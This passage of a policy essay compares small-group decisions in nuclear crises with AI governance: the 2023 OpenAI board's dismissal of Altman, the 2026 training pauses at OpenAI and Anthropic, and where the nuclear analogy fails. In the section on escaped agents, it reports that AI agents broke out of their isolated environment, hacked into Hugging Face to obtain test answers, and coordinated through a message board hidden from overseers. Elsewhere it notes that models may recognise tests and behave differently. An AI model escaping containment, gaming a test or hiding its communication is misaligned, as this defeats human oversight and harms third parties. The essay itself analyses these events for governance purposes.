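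The same bias affects comparisons of good and bad procedures. If 50 crises were handled carefully, with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war each, and 50 were handled carelessly, with a 20 per cent chance each, then on average one of the careful crises and ten of the careless ones would end in war. Researchers who could study only the crises that ended peacefully would see 49 handled carefully and 40 handled carelessly. They could not tell from those outcomes that the careless procedure was ten times as dangerous.

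Herek and colleagues could still compare smaller harms, such as damage to American interests, and found a difference. Their correlation may understate how much good procedure matters because of the absence of catastrophes from the cases, or overstate it because of hindsight in the sources. Nobody can tell from 19 cases which error is larger.

Datasets of crises also leave out crises that someone prevented. A careful leader may reject a dangerous plan before the other side hears of it, and historians then have little reason to study the decision. Zia ul-Haq, Benazir Bhutto and Karamat all turned down plans to seize the heights at Kargil. We know of their refusals mainly because Musharraf later went ahead with such a plan.

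## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, 2023

On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had prepared the decision in secret and had the legal right to make it. Within five days, Altman was returning as chief executive and three of the four were leaving the board. The dispute was about leadership and trust, not about whether to build or release a dangerous AI model. The case is therefore poor evidence of how a board would handle such a model, but it is good evidence that a board with the legal right to make a decision may be unable to enforce it when nearly everyone else refuses to cooperate.

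### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The research needed billions of dollars, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors and employees had all signed agreements putting the mission first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019).

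OpenAI's investors could not vote out its directors, although shareholders in an ordinary company usually can. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

That board shrank during 2023. Loeber, in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, records that Shivon Zilis left in March and Will Hurd in July. Six directors remained:

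- Altman;
- Greg Brockman, the chairman and OpenAI's president;
- Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist;
- Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora;
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur;
- Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

Four votes were now a majority. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

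### The evidence against Altman

Much of the evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and later accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The case put the directors' testimony and many private messages on the public record. In May 2026 an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reports. The verdict did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

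Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026). The three outside directors asked Sutskever for supporting material, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

McCauley confirmed under questioning that six matters had counted against Altman. Heath (2026), in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*, reproduces the exchange:

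- his delays over adding an AI safety expert to the board;
- his claim that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time;
- his failure to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that had gone ahead without the safety board's review;
- his failure to tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT;
- his alleged false claim that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board;
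- his alleged false claim that the legal department had told him a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need the safety board's review.

Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She also testified that Altman had not disclosed his financial stake in OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in the company.

Four of the six matters involved safety, but McCauley's complaint was about what Altman told the board and how he treated its members. There is no sign that the directors thought any of these models too dangerous to release. After leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023). But directors who cannot trust what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews would struggle to recognise a dangerous model.

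Parts of the memo were second-hand. Murati had heard a claim from another executive about Altman's departure from an earlier job, and Sutskever included it without checking with that executive. He also did not ask the lawyer whose advice Altman had allegedly misreported. Sutskever suggested several people in the memo for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had followed this up. He later said he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But the case against Altman did not rest on the memo alone, since Toner and McCauley had direct experience of several of the incidents.

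### Why the directors acted in secret

Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried it might leak.

The four directors also had reason to fear losing their majority. In April 2023 Altman had proposed that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, but Toner thought the conflict did not meet the standard the board had agreed on. In October Toner published an article that, as Sutskever remembered it, praised OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Sutskever discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported her leaving. If any of the four had left, the other three could not have outvoted Altman, Brockman and whoever filled the seat. The board had been deadlocked for months over new members, because Altman generally proposed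 people with commercial experience while others wanted AI safety experts.

These disputes help explain the secrecy, but they also gave Toner and D'Angelo a personal stake in the outcome. Their stake does not make the accusations false, but it was a good reason to have someone outside the board examine them.

On 16 November the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). Brockman, the chairman, did not know about the meeting. The other directors removed him from the board shortly afterwards, and he resigned from the company. Fortune (2023) reported that the board had not consulted OpenAI's largest investors.

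OpenAI (2023) publicly announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that the decision followed a "deliberative review process". The announcement gave no examples, so employees could not judge whether the accusation was serious.

### The reversal

Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way". By the weekend, executives were telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Her answer fitted the agreements that investors and employees had signed, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs and shares were at risk.

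The directors negotiated over Altman's return and, according to Sutskever, briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the merger talks ended because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

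Early on Monday, Murati texted Altman that things were "directionally very bad" for his return. But the staff were already organising a letter threatening mass resignation unless the board stepped down and reinstated him. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 700 of roughly 750 employees had signed. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever signed too. He testified that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed.

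Microsoft made the threat credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee to work under Altman. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, estimated that compensating them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. According to a court filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's existing intellectual property, except any artificial general intelligence. Microsoft could therefore have continued much of the work with the same people, leaving the directors in control of a company with almost no staff.

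Late on 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined as a member.

The board kept its legal powers throughout those five days, but it could not make anyone work for the chief executive it chose. Microsoft and the staff had no vote, yet together they could take away most of what the board controlled. The directors gave way first, so it is uncertain how many employees would have left or whether Microsoft would have paid so much to hire them.

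Murati might have changed this. She had supplied much of the evidence, and Toner testified that Murati's concerns had helped convince the board. But Murati did not tell her staff about her role. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The directors should have secured her public support before putting her in charge.

### Was the removal justified?

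Toner told the court that no single incident had led to the dismissal. Fortune (2026) quotes her describing a pattern in Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports a former director's testimony that Altman's deception had spread through the company. Murati's evidence is harder to dismiss as self-justification, because she had campaigned for his return. She testified that Altman would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But she also said that her concerns were entirely about management.

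Altman's supporters thought the board had endangered a successful company without good cause. Staff wrote in their letter that the directors' conduct had "undermined our mission and company". Almost none of the signers can have seen the memo, so their signatures, though strong evidence of loyalty to Altman and alarm about the company's future, are weak evidence about whether he had misled the board.

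The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The summary that OpenAI published in March 2024 attributes the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its "broad discretion". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

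This last finding is narrower than it sounds, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing compels it to. The review was also not fully independent of the settlement that brought Altman back. According to OpenAI (2023), Taylor and Summers chose the law firm, and both had joined the board as part of that settlement. McCauley testified that she had doubted that Taylor could be impartial, because he had known Altman for a long time and Altman had earlier proposed him as a director, but Sutskever said he knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence. OODA Loop (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the full report.

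The criticism of the board's procedure is much better supported, because Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. If the directors' testimony is broadly accurate, they had reasonable grounds to lose confidence in Altman, but they had not tested the evidence or prepared for the consequences of dismissing him.

### Would a different board have done the same?

All four directors in the decision group signed, so there was no formal dissent. Altman and Brockman would surely have objected, but the others had excluded them. Sutskever changed his mind only after the announcement. His reversal helped end the board's resistance, but it came too late to improve the board's decision.

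The group did not know whether all of the memo's claims were true, how the staff would react or whether Murati would support it. There is little sign that the directors considered putting the accusations to Altman, or suspending him while outside lawyers investigated. Either course would have given him time to organise against them, but he did that within a weekend anyway. An inquiry would have given the board findings to show the staff.

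The board's decision had several of Janis's procedural defects, especially the lack of a contingency plan. Groupthink is a less convincing explanation, because Sutskever seldom talked to Toner or McCauley before that autumn and the four directors were hardly a close group protecting one another's feelings. As at Kargil, secrecy excluded the people who could have pointed out the plan's weaknesses.

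The dismissal depended heavily on who was on the board. With Altman and Brockman opposed, all four other directors had to vote for it, and Sutskever had thought it unfeasible until several directors left in 2023. A more experienced board might also have decided to remove Altman, but it would probably have held an inquiry and lined up a successor first. The reversal depended less on who the directors were. Toner may have been willing to lose the company, but few boards would hold out once almost all the staff had threatened to leave and a rich competitor had offered to hire them.

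### Who controls OpenAI now

Investors wanted a more conventional company. In late 2024 they provided $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI converted into one, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, after negotiating with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. Its returns are no longer capped. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the corporation at closing and Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent.

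The Foundation can still appoint and replace every director of the company. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that a special class of share would preserve this power even if the Foundation sold its stake. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt a model's release, which the 2023 board never tried to do. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that an agreement with California gives the committee this power even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release the model.

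It is less clear that the Foundation would act against the company. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes as a fundamental conflict of interest. Altman is one of the nine, and of the four directors who dismissed him, only D'Angelo is still on the board. In June 2026 OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing (AP, 2026), and the following month it appointed two bank chief executives to its boards.

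The Foundation also has much more to lose than the old nonprofit did. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that calls it the largest charity in the United States. Most of its wealth depends on the value of OpenAI's shares. If the directors dismissed a chief executive whom investors trusted, staff could still leave, and the charity could lose tens of billions of dollars. Even a director who cared only about its charitable work would therefore have a reason to hesitate.

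In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the AI safety experts the deadlocked board had considered in 2023. The Foundation lists him as a member of the safety committee and a non-voting observer on the company's board.

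## Decisions to delay or withhold AI models, 2026

In 2026 executives at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to train or release, a decision the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 never faced. OpenAI interrupted some of its training in August after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. In November Anthropic announced that it had put off training its next model and paused the general release of new ones. It also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build better ones.

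A company makes at least three decisions about a model: whether to train it, whether to let its own staff use it, and whether to release it to customers. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for solving problems, writing code and behaving as its developers want. Withholding a finished model from customers is only a partial safeguard, because staff can still use it to build a more capable successor. A model that can operate computers may also do damage while the company is training or testing it.

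### Who decides

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less responsible companies would take the lead. It also argued that the old policy discouraged it from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause. The commitment had never been absolute, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it saw fit.

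Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report suspected violations anonymously. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that includes its reasons for going ahead with its models. If those reasons rest partly on the argument that the models add little to the existing risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust's trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also require the board's approval before it deploys any model above a certain capability, which implies that executives can normally proceed without it.

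Since April the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Its strongest power is indirect: Anthropic designed the Trust to choose a majority of the company's directors. Such a power can be hard to use against a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's board found in 2023.

At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release a model, unless the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee intervenes. The company's Preparedness Framework rates dangerous capabilities, and the highest rating is "critical". In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) notes that the framework calls for OpenAI to halt development if it builds a model with critical hacking capabilities.

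Applying these thresholds takes a great deal of judgement. In February Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective assessments than it would like. By August OpenAI had the same problem applying its threshold for hacking.

### OpenAI's escaped agents and the two-week pause

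In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, broke out of their isolated environment. They hacked through OpenAI's systems to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI first reported that it had been evaluating the agents' hacking skills, but its staff later explained at a security conference that many of the agents were still in training. The agents had been coordinating through a message board they had set up inside OpenAI, and the company did not notice it for months.

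The agents did little damage when they attacked another company, but they did so before anyone had decided to release them. A procedure that starts with a finished model and a test result does not cover that risk. The executives also could not have weighed the risk of the message board, because they did not know the board existed.

In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out critical hacking capabilities in one of its models, and that its forthcoming Astra model might have them. It said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy while it improved security. According to Bilge, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI had said only that Astra might have critical capabilities, so its executives had to decide how much doubt justified stopping. Astra still reached customers before long. By November the research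 group Epoch AI was testing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, as it reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

Within about a week of the August announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which judged whether models had reached the framework's thresholds. OpenAI denied this. The newspaper's sources said the company had moved senior researchers into other teams, so the two sides may partly disagree about what counts as dismantling. Researchers can assess a model from another team, but they may find it harder to deliver an unwelcome verdict, especially if their manager is responsible for finishing the model. OpenAI had already disbanded one safety team, Superalignment, less than a year after promising it a fifth of the company's computing power.

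### Anthropic's three delays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced the company's measures on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also proposed new laws. News headlines described a pause in releasing the next model, but Amodei announced several different measures.

In the first decision, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the explanation. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend, and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.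 He used the word "we" for whoever had made the decision.

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests and answers. Amodei admitted that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had limited its staff's use of one frontier model as well, while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. Customers already had Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which launched on 9 November according to Anthropic's *Announcements*.

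The third measure is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. He proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and compared such a wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor.

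### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use whatever its researchers have learned when pretraining starts in January.

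The 14-day wait could matter more, because it would apply to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effects of this wait and of the longer one that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
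|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The two sets of estimates agree well, but they aren't independent, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. They explain that a wait delays researchers less than it seems to, because they carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

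In his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, gaining one year would require waiting nearly six months after every model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to about 85 km/h when the driver should stop.

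Anthropic said the six-week delay was to improve security and alignment, which an estimate in days doesn't measure. If the weights are much harder to steal in January, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. The estimate is a better argument against calling the delay a serious slowdown.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the next stage, as it would have done anyway. The launch on 9 November is compatible with this. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic's public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports some evidence that the company was giving up other work. It had already moved dozens of technical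 staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is little evidence of the eventual cost, but it suggests that a short delay is easier for a chief executive to defend to shareholders than Amodei's talk of sacrifice implies. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei also said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months.

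### Employees who objected

In July employees of several frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. They warned that AI capabilities might soon advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman and then signed the letter demanding his return, also signed the statement.

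Amodei used the phrase for the title of his September essay, and Altman and Elon Musk quickly responded favourably to his proposal. But Amodei attributed his change of mind to AI's faster progress since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face. The employees may not have persuaded him, but only made it easier for him to speak out.

Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent. In November Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters.

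Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

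Amodei announced the training delay six days later. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the Axios report appeared. There is no public evidence of whether the employees' fears influenced the decision. Threatening to leave might have given employees leverage, since OpenAI's staff had reversed a board decision that way in 2023. In 2026 employees signed statements and a few resigned, but they made no comparable threat to leave unless a company stopped training.

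### What the outside assessors can do

In September Amodei promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic then brought in staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and also worked with SecureBio and Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the terms for six METR staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

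*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes similar agreements that OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison overstates their power, because a bank supervisor is backed by a regulator's legal powers, while METR is there at the company's invitation. The evaluators cannot stop a training run, but they can still belong to the decision group, as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs does in a nuclear launch, if executives hear from them before deciding and might change their minds as a result. Evaluators who report only after a decision can inform the public but cannot affect that decision.

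Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the expected harm from its models' known alignment problems is low. It also acknowledges that the models might have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes, and might recognise tests more often than it realises. In one section, Claude, the company's own AI, reviews the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, covers METR's questions about the method behind these reports. Williams and Freund had complained in the spring that Anthropic was in effect assessing itself. Giving METR access partly answers their complaint, but Anthropic still decides how to respond to METR's findings.

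### Too self-serving or too weak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), accusing Anthropic of seeking rules that would serve its own interests. Trent makes much the same charge, arguing that slowing frontier development protects the companies already at the frontier. A leading company does have something to gain if everyone has to slow down together.

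Anthropic's proposals partly support Sacks's accusation. In October Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden so much state law that he was not sure it was better than no bill. That fits the accusation. But in November Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. He also wanted the government to be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models, which would affect Anthropic as much as anyone. A company that only wanted protection would probably not make these requests, though a large company can afford audits and evaluators more easily than a small one.

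Karpf (2026) raises a more lasting objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. He wrote this in September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. His point holds whatever Amodei's motives are, because Anthropic chose the six weeks, the 14 days and the standard for its classifiers, and it can change any of them.

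Other critics think Anthropic should do far more. Lifland argues that the companies should stop AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He expects making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This is close to the argument that persuaded Truman to pursue the hydrogen bomb.

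In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Amodei's whole "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic stays at the frontier so that other companies copy its safety practices. He replies that they also copy its speed, and that Anthropic's safety practices are still inadequate. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

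A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post gave rough numbers to support continuing. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 50 per cent chance of developing it first, continuing gives an overall chance of 70 per cent, against 60 per cent if Anthropic alone stops. But if its presence in the race makes everyone hurry, and that lowers both chances by ten percentage points, continuing also gives 60 per cent. The case for continuing therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured well.

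### Individuals, company culture and competition

Two companies with different leaders held back training within a few months of each other, which suggests that circumstances strongly influenced the decisions. Johnson notes that models from Google and Meta had also escaped from test environments that summer. A company whose agents have just broken into another business has an obvious reason to stop and improve its security, whoever is in charge.

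Anthropic's training delay is better evidence of a leader's or a company's influence, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it. It is harder to say whether the leader or the company mattered more. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. If he or another senior colleague had been chief executive, Anthropic would probably still have delayed training for some period. The likely replacements also share the belief that brought them to the company, that AI is very dangerous but careful people should build it anyway. Someone who wanted to stop building AI altogether would have been as unlikely to become Anthropic's chief executive as a pacifist would have been to become president in 1960.

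Competition seems to have limited how long they would wait. Amodei compared the six-week delay with the few months that separate the leading companies, and Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause because it feared falling behind. *Pacing the Frontier* described the same pressure on every company not to slow down alone. A more cautious chief executive might have chosen three months, but a year's delay would have put Anthropic well behind its American rivals and perhaps behind Chinese companies too.

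The companies have begun to discuss limits they could all adopt. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company commit not to cross certain capability limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within a limit on loss alone and still make its models much more capable. Amodei has also warned that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without the government's support.

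## Where the comparison between nuclear and AI decisions holds and where it fails

A limit that every AI company accepted would resemble an arms control agreement, and researchers who study AI policy often look to nuclear history for models. Most of them want to know which treaties and agencies to copy, and they have paid much less attention to how small groups reach decisions.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

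*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Hatz sorts them into four areas: the early development of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety regulation. None of these areas is about how small groups make decisions. This may be partly because she searched for keywords such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "nonproliferation", which could easily miss a study of Kennedy's advisers.

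Ord's study of the atomic bomb project comes close to the subject, as does Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's study of the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberations, and the Kargil case supports this claim.

Critics think the two technologies are too different to compare. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that AI has countless ordinary uses, that private companies lead its development and that software is easy to copy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close match, because it can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid approaches that failed and make radical proposals easier to discuss.

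Her reply is most convincing when the nuclear precedent serves as a warning. According to a RAND study that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could reject an AI treaty for the same reason, even if chips are very different from uranium. The decision groups are also easier to compare than the technologies, because people are as reluctant to contradict a chief executive as a president. But the groups differ in what they control, how much they know and how many rivals they face.

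### Testing the comparison

Truman could stop the atomic bombing with one instruction because his government owned the bombs and commanded the crews. AI executives have much less control. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. A company's staff can also leave for another company, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023 after the board fired Sam Altman. Truman's order is therefore a misleading precedent for a company board. Kargil is a more useful precedent for governments that have to oversee such companies. Sharif depended on his generals for information about their own operation, and they misled him. A government that learns about a company's models mainly from the company is in a similar position, even if nobody means to deceive it.

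The missile crisis can also be a misleading precedent, because Kennedy and his advisers knew they were making a momentous decision. At an AI company, the dangerous step may look like one of many routine ones, such as extending a training run or letting an agent use the internet. The events of 1945 are a better guide. Committees chose targets, Groves drafted an order, and nobody asked the president whether to use the bomb. Presidential control became much firmer when Marshall wrote that using the next bomb required the president's express authority. An AI company could similarly name in advance the steps that need a particular person's approval, so that work would stop at those steps unless someone argued for continuing.

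Kennedy and Khrushchev both feared nuclear war, which helped them settle. Experts disagree far more about the risks of AI. The physicists who asked in 1942 whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere faced a problem closer to the one AI poses. They had to judge, in secret and with a motive to continue, whether a catastrophe nobody had ever seen was possible. But they could compare the energy a reaction would gain with the energy it would lose, and there is no equivalent calculation for advanced AI. The Baruch Plan failed even though Hiroshima had shown everyone what the bomb could do, which is a reason to doubt that a visible AI disaster would bring agreement, as some people hope.

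A warhead also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Physicists badly underestimated the Castle Bravo explosion, but they learned of their error from the test. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence. In this respect an AI agent is more like a soldier than a warhead, and the Soviet officers who shot down the U-2 over Cuba are a useful warning. The submarine captains are a less reliable comparison, because they feared for their own lives and so had a reason to hesitate that an AI agent might not have.

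AI companies usually have weeks or months to decide, so Petrov's few minutes are a poor guide to a decision like Anthropic's six-week delay. The hydrogen bomb debate, which lasted about four months, is a better guide, but it also shows that time alone is not enough, because nobody used those months to turn the Fermi–Rabi pledge into a plan. Armed forces that use AI may have much less time. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports a warning that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. Petrov's experience is directly relevant to that decision.

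The number of rivals may be the most important difference. Kennedy needed to reach an agreement only with Khrushchev and could keep part of it secret. A secret promise would be of little use among several AI companies, because the others could not tell whether a company was keeping it. According to experts cited by Fortune (2026), no company can credibly slow down alone. If each of five companies independently had a 70 per cent chance of keeping a promise to stop, the chance that all five would keep it would be about 17 per cent (0.7⁵).

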